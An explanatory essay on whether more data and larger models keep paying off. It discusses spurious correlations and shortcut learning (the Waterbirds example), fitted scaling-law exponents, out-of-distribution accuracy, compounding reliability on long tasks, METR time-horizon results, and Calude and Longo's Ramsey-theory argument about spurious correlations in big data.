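# Diminishing returns from more data and larger models: spurious correlations and the quality of decisions

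## What spurious correlations and returns to scale are

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into predictions. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the examples developers supply, called the training data. Often each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the right answer, called the label. The model learns to predict the label from whichever properties of the input, called features, correlate with it. Adding more examples or parameters usually improves the predictions, though by less each time. The value of this improvement depends partly on whether the features that correlate with a label in the training data still do so where people use the model.

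### Birds and backgrounds

Suppose a model has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most pictures of gulls and ducks have water behind the bird, and most pictures of woodpeckers have trees. The model can classify most photographs correctly from the background alone.

The link between background and label is a *spurious correlation*, an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably where the model is used. If the model relies on this link, the resulting decision rule ("water in the picture, so a waterbird") is a *shortcut*. The shape of the bill and feet is a *core feature* because its relation to the label holds across the settings of interest. Photographs are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they come from a different population or setting than the training data, for example pictures of gulls feeding on an inland rubbish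 tip.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same distinction in symbols, splitting the input x into a core part x_c and a spurious part x_s. For a label y, the probability p(x_c | y) is the same in training and testing, while p(x_s | y) changes. For example, gulls have the same bill in both sets of photographs, but might have water behind them in 95% of the training photographs and 50% of the test photographs.

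The damage is easy to miss in an average. The figures below are invented and describe a model that relies heavily on the background, tested on 2,000 photographs with the same 95-to-5 mix as its training data.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Landbird on land | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 30 | 60% |
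| All | 2,000 | 1,912 | 95.6% |

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. A subgroup is a combination of label and spurious feature (or of label and data source). The model's worst-group accuracy here is 40%, and it would score 74% on a test with equal numbers in all four groups. A second model that uses only the bird and gets 93% right in every group would score lower than the first on the ordinary test (93% against 95.6%), although it is far better on gulls at the tip.

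*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows a real model relying on a spurious correlation. Its Waterbirds dataset was made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of land birds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. On test images, a standard image model averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. It scored 100% on every combination in the training images, so training accuracy didn't reveal the problem.

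A model may use the background even when the bird is clearly visible, because many *training solutions* fit the labels, and the labels alone do not determine which one the developer intended. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists some reasons a model may favor the background: it may be simpler to learn, or the core features may be noisier (a distant or half-hidden bird), which makes the shortcut the better predictor on the data at hand. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds that a shortcut and the intended rule can score equally well when the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so only systematically different data will distinguish them.

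Statisticians use "spurious" in another sense, for any correlation that is not causal. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tidal range, which correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon's phase drives both. Neither causes the other, so a statistician calls the correlation spurious, but it is stable and would work well enough for predicting tides. Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers seldom apply the causal definition and instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether it does harm. The definition above is based on generalisation, and it makes spuriousness relative to a purpose, so the water would be the core feature if the task were to classify habitats.

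### Chance patterns and systematic patterns

Some spurious correlations are accidents of a small sample. For example, the waterbirds in a collection of 100 photographs might happen to face left more often than the landbirds. The correlation coefficient (which runs from −1 to 1) between two unrelated features typically differs from zero by about 1/√n when computed from n examples, which is 0.1 for 100 photographs and 0.01 for 10,000. Bell and Wang describe an apparent link between the moon's phase and air pollution that disappears in a new sample. Adding more examples fixes this kind of error, at least for a fixed list of features, though a mathematical theorem implies that any large enough dataset contains patterns of some sort.

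Other spurious correlations are systematic and come from how the data were collected. If a dataset has equal numbers of two kinds of bird, and 95% of each kind appear against their usual background, the correlation between background and label is 0.9. Two million photographs gathered in the same way would also give 0.9, estimated more precisely. The survey on shortcuts distinguishes two sources of these correlations. Some already exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time on water, and a photographer who photographs birds wherever they happen to be will reproduce them. Selection creates others. If one photographer supplied all the waterbird pictures and signed each one, the signature would predict the label, though no such link exists in nature.

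Bell and Wang, as well as Geirhos and colleagues, describe a medical case from 2018 that illustrates the second origin. A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Both the token and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals, so the token predicted the diagnosis fairly well. The model did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. More scans from the original hospitals would not have removed the correlation, because they would have carried the same tokens.

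Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2020 that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. For the systematic kind, this is true almost by definition if the method of collection stays the same. The extra data could still help a learning algorithm avoid shortcuts, because they include more counterexamples. With the 95-to-5 split, a collection of 2,000 photographs has 50 waterbirds on land, and a collection of two million has 50,000, which is the same share. Experiments are needed to show whether an algorithm uses the extra counterexamples.

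### The scaling law

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how test loss falls as data, parameters or computing power (compute) grow. Loss is a measure of prediction error. For a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to the word that actually came, in units called nats. The usual formula for data is

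L(D) = E + B·D^(−β)

- L(D) is the test loss after training on an amount of data D.
- D counts examples, or for text, words or tokens (whole words or pieces of words).
- E is the floor, the loss that remains however much data the developers add. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) identifies it for language with the entropy of natural text: the words so far do not fully determine the next one.
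- B sets how large the removable part of the loss is at a given D.
- β, the exponent, sets how fast that part shrinks.

The removable part, L(D) − E = B·D^(−β), is the *excess loss*. Doubling D multiplies it by 2^(−β), so each doubling of the data removes the share 1 − 2^(−β) of the excess loss, whatever the dataset's initial size. Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. Zhao and Ren (2026) derive this multiplier in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* for any resource that follows such a curve.

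*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a recent value of β. Frank trained copies of a small language model, GPT-2-small, on 18 nested samples of speech to and by children, from half a million to 24 million words, and fitted E ≈ 2.94 nats, B ≈ 312 and β ≈ 0.32. With that β, doubling the data removes about 20% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes about 9 times the data. In Frank's fit, doubling from 0.5 to 1 million words lowers the loss by roughly 0.9 nats. Doubling from 12 to 24 million words takes 24 times as many new words and lowers the loss by roughly 0.3 nats.

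The best-known exponent, β ≈ 0.095, is much smaller and older. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* for models trained on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. At that exponent, doubling the data reduces the loss by about 6%, and halving the loss takes roughly 1,500 times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the number as a sign of diminishing returns. It is outdated as a guide to present systems, and it also measures something slightly different. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula with no floor, so their 6% is a share of the whole loss, including any part that more data could never remove.

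*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six language models of different sizes with and without a floor, and the exponent for model size changed by nearly a factor of two. Leaving out the floor makes the exponent too low, because the total loss, which includes the floor, falls more slowly in proportion than the excess loss alone. If the data exponent of 2020 were too low by the same factor, the 1,500 would shrink to about 40. That is only an illustration, but the corrected exponent would be close to the value of about 0.20 that *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) gives as typical.

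| Exponent β | Where it comes from | Excess loss removed per doubling | Data needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | Frank, 2026 | about 20% | about 9 times |
| 0.20 | *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws*, 2026 | about 13% | 32 times |
| 0.095 | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 (no floor) | about 6% | roughly 1,500 times |

None of these is universal. Zhao and Ren treat an exponent as valid only for the family of models and the range of data that produced it, and changing the data source can shift both the slope and the floor. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why by predicting the data exponent from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much a longer context narrows down the next token. The predictions matched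 measured curves on two text collections.

Model size adds a similar term. With N as the number of parameters, the combined formula is L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), where A and α do for parameters what B and β do for data. If N is fixed, L cannot fall below E + A·N^(−α), however much data is added. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), further data then mostly repeats what the model is too small to represent, while a large model with little data has parameters it cannot use.

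### Diminishing, zero and negative returns

Returns are *diminishing* when each further unit of data or model size helps, but by less than the one before. They are *zero* when a further unit changes nothing, and *negative* when it makes the chosen measure worse. Under the scaling formula, returns can only be diminishing, because with B and β above zero the loss never stops falling but falls ever more slowly. Eventually the gain is too small to detect or to be worth the money. Evidence of negative returns has to come from a case the formula does not fit, or from a different measure.

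Frank describes his language models as having constant proportional returns, meaning that each doubling removes the same fraction of the excess loss, but their returns per word still diminish. Children in his data had rising proportional returns, since the proportion they gained from additional experience increased as they grew older.

A flat curve also makes planning hard, because a small error in predicted accuracy becomes a large error in the amount of data needed. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier that needed 900,000 pictures to reach 67% accuracy, and tried to predict that requirement from its results on the first 600,000. Their fitted curves missed the accuracy by 1 to 6 percentage points and the number of pictures by 120,000 to 310,000.

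### Three things to measure

Whether more data helps depends on which of three measures is used, and a gain on one does not imply a gain on the others. The first is loss on similar data, the quantity in the scaling law. The second is OOD accuracy, such as accuracy on a rebalanced set of bird photographs or on a new hospital's scans. The third is *decision value*, which is how much a better prediction improves the outcome of an action.

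Sometimes the first two improve together. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as on web text, and the loss on books and Wikipedia improved roughly in step with the loss on web text, with a constant penalty for the change of source. But one can also differ greatly between models while the other barely changes. Sagawa and colleagues trained two models on Waterbirds for a single pass through the data, one to minimise the average loss and the other to minimise the loss of the worst group. Average test accuracy was 93.8% for the first model and 93.2% for the second, while worst-group accuracy was 6.7% for the first and 86.0% for the second.

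The same gap can open as a dataset grows. Suppose the developers of the bird model in the invented table double their photographs without changing how they collect them. Accuracy rises from 98% to 99% on the two common groups and falls by two points on each of the two rare groups. Average accuracy then rises from 95.6% to about 96.5%, a positive return on the new photographs, while worst-group accuracy drops from 40% to 38%, a negative return.

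A prediction's value for decisions depends on what people do with it. Suppose a warden closes a lakeside path whenever a model puts the chance of nesting waterbirds above 50%. If a better model raises the estimate from 90% to 95% where birds are nesting, its loss is lower, but the decision is the same because the path was already closed. Raising the estimate from 45% to 55% at a single site with nesting birds may barely change the average loss, but it leads the warden to close the path.

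## The view that scaling keeps paying

People who expect scaling to keep paying usually accept that each doubling of data or parameters lowers a model's loss by less than the doubling before. They argue that loss understates what the extra spending buys. Their case has four premises:

1. Test loss has fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude of data, parameters and compute, so developers can plan on further gains.
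2. Larger datasets tend to be more varied. They show an object in more contexts, which weakens each shortcut.
3. Models that do better on data like their training data have tended to do better out of distribution too.
4. Small gains in reliability compound over long tasks, so a model that errs slightly less often can finish much longer pieces of work.

Olawale Salaudeen, who studies how models perform on unfamiliar data, described a strong form of this view in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*. He observed that researchers in his field tend to assume that standard training on a very large dataset guarantees accuracy in deployment, but he thinks this assumption fails in some critical situations.

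### Predictable loss and varied data

The least disputed evidence for this view is that loss falls predictably with scale. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that some of the trends they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude. This regularity lets a developer fit a curve to small training runs and estimate the loss of a large run before starting it. But the curve predicts loss on text like the training text. A model that relied on spurious correlations would follow the same curve, as long as those correlations held in the test data.

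The premise about variety applies directly to shortcuts, and the bird photographs show how variety is supposed to weaken them. In the invented collection of 2,000, the background matches the label 95% of the time, so a rule based on the background beats a rule based on the bird that is right 93% of the time. Suppose we add 2,000 photographs from a reserve where both kinds of bird appear equally often on water and on land. The background then matches the label in 2,900 of 4,000 photographs, or 72.5%. The correlation between background and label falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the rule based on the bird becomes the better predictor on the training data itself.

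Another 2,000 photographs from the original source would have changed nothing, so the benefit comes from the variety of the new data rather than the amount. The new sources must also include enough cases where the spurious correlation doesn't hold. If photographers everywhere find ducks on water, ducks and water will still be correlated in a collection from a hundred countries. People who hold this view expect web-scale data to be varied enough for most purposes, and image-text models are the main test of that.

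### Accuracy on the line

The evidence for the premise about OOD accuracy comes mainly from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each one on fresh data from the same source as its training data and on data from a different source. They plotted each model's two accuracies against each other, stretching both axes so that differences near 100% stayed visible. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

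| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | New photographs collected by a similar procedure | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | New photographs collected by a similar procedure | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife camera images, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
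| Wildlife camera images, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

In one experiment, Miller and colleagues varied only the amount of data, training models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the full set. Smaller subsets gave lower accuracy on both tests, but the models stayed on the same line (R² of 0.99). More data of the same kind therefore raised OOD accuracy predictably, but it did not move models above the line, where OOD accuracy would be higher than their accuracy on familiar data predicts. Only a different kind of data sometimes moved them above it. On the wildlife images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a separate line from models trained from scratch.

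*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) lists several earlier benchmark studies that had also found this pattern. In a related study, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used seven collections of datasets to compare ordinary training with methods designed specifically for unfamiliar data. They found that ordinary training, carefully done, matched the best of those methods.

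Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. They trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one, so a developer could not have chosen between them using the first figure alone. The difference lay largely in how hospitals stain and image tissue, much like the metal tokens in the pneumonia case.

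Later work has weakened the premise in three ways. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on other data. They proved a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a simple linear classifier under these conditions. Spurious features can produce the same reversal.

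Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets for groups of related examples on which the straight-line relationship doesn't hold, and found them across widely used benchmarks. A test set can show a straight line overall and still contain a group of examples on which better models do worse, just as the average accuracy in the bird table hid an accuracy of 40% on waterbirds on land.

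The third problem is the choice of tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, on which Salaudeen also worked, argues that many popular benchmarks don't contain the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are meant to measure. For example, the people who re-collected the photographs in the table copied the original procedure closely, so most correlations between background and label probably survived. A straight line on such a test is good evidence that more data help with mild changes of source, but weak evidence about a change that reverses a shortcut.

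### How small gains compound

The premise about long tasks rests on a short calculation. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of finishing is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. To find the length the model completes half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n·ln p = ln 0.5, so

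n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The same method works for any other success rate, with that rate in place of 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |

When p is close to 1, n is approximately 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time. The same gain in accuracy therefore adds far more steps when the model is already reliable. Improving from 90% to 91% per step adds less than one step to that length, while improving from 98% to 99% adds about 35.

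Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this result to argue that tests made of short questions make progress look slower than it is. To go from 64 steps to 128, then 256, a model needs accuracies per step of about 98.9%, 99.5% and 99.7%. On a chart, accuracy per step would flatten even as the task length doubled each time. If a model's economic value comes from the length of the tasks it can finish, they argue, more spending on scale might be worthwhile.

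Returns to data still diminish under this calculation. Suppose, generously, that the error rate per step shrinks in proportion to the excess loss, with the exponent of 0.32 that Frank measured. Doubling the data would then lengthen the task by about 25%, and each doubling of the length would take about 9 times the data. Length grows faster than accuracy but more slowly than the dataset. Under these assumptions, scaling is worthwhile only if a task twice as long is valuable enough to justify the extra data.

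An error rate that no amount of data removes would also limit how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. If one step in a thousand fails because the instructions are ambiguous, no model can complete tasks longer than 693 steps at least half the time. And 50% is a low standard for many uses. The last column of the table shows that a model that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only 10 steps with 99% reliability.

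### An experiment on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether larger models can carry out longer tasks. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the sequence of words, the experiment measured only whether it could carry out the plan. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, with 100 runs each.

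All the models except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, the largest Qwen3, made an error within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Larger models kept the total correct for clearly more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not appear to shrink with size. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any family. The finding still supports the premise, since testing only the first turn would have missed nearly all of the difference between the models.

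The steps are not independent. A model with a constant 99% accuracy would have lasted 69 turns, but the largest Qwen3 lasted fewer than 15 because its accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way continues a record full of errors with more errors.

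Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was fully correct, became less accurate when it contained errors. A different kind of training removed this effect. "Thinking" models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before answering, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

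The formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent (a model that takes actions with tools) can often notice a failed step and repeat it. If a model with 99% accuracy per step caught and repaired nine errors in ten, its effective error rate would fall to 0.1%, and it would complete a 693-step task half the time, instead of a 69-step task. This gain may have little to do with scale, and telling a model to check its work doesn't guarantee it. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their earlier totals, some made arithmetic mistakes while checking, and others ran out of room for text.

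Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, and the task is artificial. The researchers consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, which offer many possible actions and more than one correct plan.

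### The record at the frontier

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks that resemble real work is the *time horizon* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to complete most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

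Time horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because the task set contained few long tasks. METR considers any value above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

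In November 2026, METR published results on a new set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In its original 2025 paper, METR estimated a doubling time of seven months.

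Frontier models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, have also kept rising. Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025.

The growth of horizons looks like the compounding that Sinha and colleagues describe, but METR's data suggest that it also partly reflects models learning to do new things. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result six times in a row. Most failures therefore came from something particular to the task, not from chance slips spread evenly over its steps.

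METR also does not count a series of independent short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

Progress is less clear where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two such tests from the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds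 that models handle far shorter tasks in real research work than on benchmarks. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

### What the gains can be credited to

Even a steady rise in these measures would not show that more data or more parameters produced it, because successive frontier models differ in other ways too. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. They also let models use more compute for each answer (inference compute) and change which data they train on. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model. If that is right, the improvement cannot have come from a larger training run.

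In the addition experiment, neither DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, nor Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could reliably add more than six numbers in one reply without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason in writing, managed more than 100. The two DeepSeek models are the same size, so the difference came from the additional training and the longer answers. Sinha and colleagues also used a similar amount of compute to generate many short answers and take a majority vote, which helped only slightly.

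*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 then answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's horizons run to many hours and have doubled several times a year. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap between the trends doesn't precisely measure what long reasoning and tools contribute, but it suggests that much of the recent growth depends on them.

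METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to explain why progress at the company sped up. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and tentatively credits about 80% of it to researchers' use of AI. METR's finding about compute concerns only the increase in pace, so training compute may still account for much of the underlying growth.

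Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also varies with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 times across analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers work faster has a reason to buy more computers for their experiments, and in his model, accounting for that extra compute lowers the share due to AI to less than half. Both explanations concern how quickly a company finds better methods, and in neither does the faster pace come from simply training a larger model on more data.

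Defenders of scaling can reply that reinforcement learning and long reasoning are also forms of scaling, since both improve with more compute. Sinha and colleagues take this position, and their results support it. But this claim differs from the one about data and parameters, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

The supply of data makes the distinction matter in practice. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes AI companies as exhausting public data and turning to private sources. For example, OpenAI agreed to pay the publisher News Corp more than $250 million over five years, and Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year. Plenty of data remains in company databases and behind logins, but it costs money and often comes with legal restrictions. Developers can also generate synthetic data with a model, but according to Oderinwale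 and Kazlauskas it cannot fully replace varied real-world data for unusual cases and new subjects, which are the cases where the premise about variety depends most on fresh examples.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign at Anthropic that limits on data, compute or algorithms would seriously slow progress over the following 12 months. METR added that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

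## The view that larger datasets contain more spurious correlations

Some critics of scaling go beyond claiming diminishing returns. They argue that meaningless patterns multiply faster than meaningful ones as a dataset grows, so extra data can make learning harder. Their argument starts from correct theorems about large sets, but what these theorems imply for a model that learns from real data is disputed.

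*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) is a reply to a 2008 *Wired* essay in which Chris Anderson claimed that with enough data, correlations make causal theories unnecessary. Calude, a computer scientist, and Longo, a mathematician, accept that correlations can be useful before anyone understands them. For example, Chinese doctors noticed in the tenth century that a mild smallpox infection could prevent more severe illness. Calude and Longo reject only the idea that searching for correlations could replace theory.

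### Patterns that size guarantees

Calude and Longo first ask whether a regularity in past data will recur. The mathematician Mark Kac proved that the average time certain systems take to return to an earlier state is one divided by the probability of that state. Suppose 100 numbered balls start in one urn, and every second someone draws a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. All the balls will eventually be back in the first urn, but this takes 2^100 seconds on average, about 3 trillion times the age of the universe.

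Waiting for the same situation to recur is therefore a poor way to forecast a system with many parts. But a model can recognise a bird without having seen the same scene before, because it can use the shape of the bill, which appears in thousands of otherwise different photographs.

The main argument uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a set must be before it has to contain a regular pattern. In the standard example, any party of six includes at least three guests who all know each other or at least three who are all strangers. One guest, Ann, must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three of them. If she knows three, and any two of those three know each other, then those two and Ann all know each other. If no two of them do, the three are all strangers. The same reasoning works if the three are strangers to Ann.

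Van der Waerden's theorem applies the idea to sequences. The string 01100110 contains no three equal digits at equal spacing. Adding a 0 to the end creates such a pattern at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 creates one at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 binary strings of nine digits contain one. For any number of equal digits, every long enough binary string contains that many at equal spacing.

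Calude and Longo treat a database as a string of this kind, or as a set whose members an analyst relates by some rule. Whatever the rule, a large enough database contains a group whose members are all related in the same way. This holds even if coin tosses produced the database, so such a pattern is not evidence of a cause.

But the guaranteed patterns are tiny compared with the data. A string of 100 trillion binary digits (about 12.5 terabytes) has roughly 5 × 10^25 sets of 100 evenly spaced positions. If the digits are random, the chance that all 100 digits in a given set match is about 1.6 × 10^(−30). The expected number of matching sets is below 0.0001, so most strings of this length contain none. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a pattern of even 100 digits in a string this long.

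### From "patterns exist" to "most are spurious"

To show that most correlations are spurious, Calude and Longo need a definition of "spurious" that doesn't depend on any theory of the subject. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. This is narrower than the definition used so far, because it covers chance patterns but not systematic ones such as the metal token in the X-rays. They acknowledge that a correlation can be spurious for other reasons.

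Calude and Longo then count how many databases are random. A string is compressible if a program shorter than the string can print it, which requires the string to have some regularity. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2^((1−a)n) programs short enough to compress a string by a fraction a of its length. The fraction of strings that compress by that much is therefore below 2^(−an), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With n = 2,048 and a = 0.136, a value taken from a website's test of file-compression programs, it is below 10^(−82). They conclude that almost all large databases are random, and that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

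The conclusion does not follow for real data, because the calculation counts possible databases, not the correlations inside one database, and gives every possible database the same weight. Similarly, most books in a library are readable even though almost every possible arrangement of letters is gibberish.

Language models provide evidence that text is far from random. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 words would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats per word. Frank's fit for speech to and by children had a floor of 2.94 nats. A lower loss on unseen text means the text can be stored in fewer bits, so a model that does better than uniform guessing on unseen text has found regularities that carry over to it.

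### Rows and columns

A dataset can be larger because it has more examples, which are rows, or more measurements of each example, which are columns. The table shows how many pairs of columns would have a correlation stronger than 0.3, positive or negative, if every column were independent, normally distributed noise.

| Columns | Rows | Pairs of columns | Expected pairs beyond 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
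| 1,000 | 100 | 499,500 | about 1,210 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | practically none |
| 10,000 | 100 | 49,995,000 | about 121,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 49,995,000 | practically none |

(A common approximation gives 1,150 and 115,000 instead.) Ten times as many columns produce about a hundred times as many chance correlations, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of columns. Collecting ten times as many rows removes nearly all of them. Setter (2015), in *Spurious Correlations*, found the same pattern in simulations. With ten observations per variable, the proportion of chance correlations was the same for 100 variables as for 10,000.

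Adding rows also reduces spurious correlations much faster than adding columns increases them. With 1,000 columns, about 240 rows are enough to bring the expected number of column pairs with a correlation beyond 0.3 down to one. With 10,000 columns, it takes about 330 rows, which is only about 40% more.

A larger training set mainly adds rows. It also adds some columns, because new documents contain new words and names, and a larger model can construct more features from the same input. But the table's last line shows that even if rows and columns both grow tenfold, from 100 rows and 1,000 columns, the chance correlations beyond 0.3 disappear.

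Calude and Longo's warning applies better to an analyst who reports every statistically significant correlation. At the usual 5% threshold, about 25,000 of the 499,500 pairs of columns pass by chance, however many rows there are. But these correlations get weaker as rows are added. With 1,000 rows, a correlation of just over 0.06 is significant, and it accounts for only 0.4% of the variation in either column. A model that weights patterns by how well they predict would lose little by including it.

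### What a check on new data removes

Calude and Longo argue that no algorithm can distinguish the chance patterns they describe from meaningful correlations. This may be true of a single fixed database, but developers can test a pattern on held-out data, which was not used to train the model.

The dataset with 10,000 columns and 100 rows had 121,000 pairs that were correlated by chance. In 100 new rows, each pair has about a 0.12% probability of again showing a correlation above 0.3 in the same direction, so about 150 would remain. Another 100 rows would probably eliminate all of those. A developer who tries thousands of patterns against the same small held-out set can still mistake a chance pattern for a real one, but more rows fix that too.

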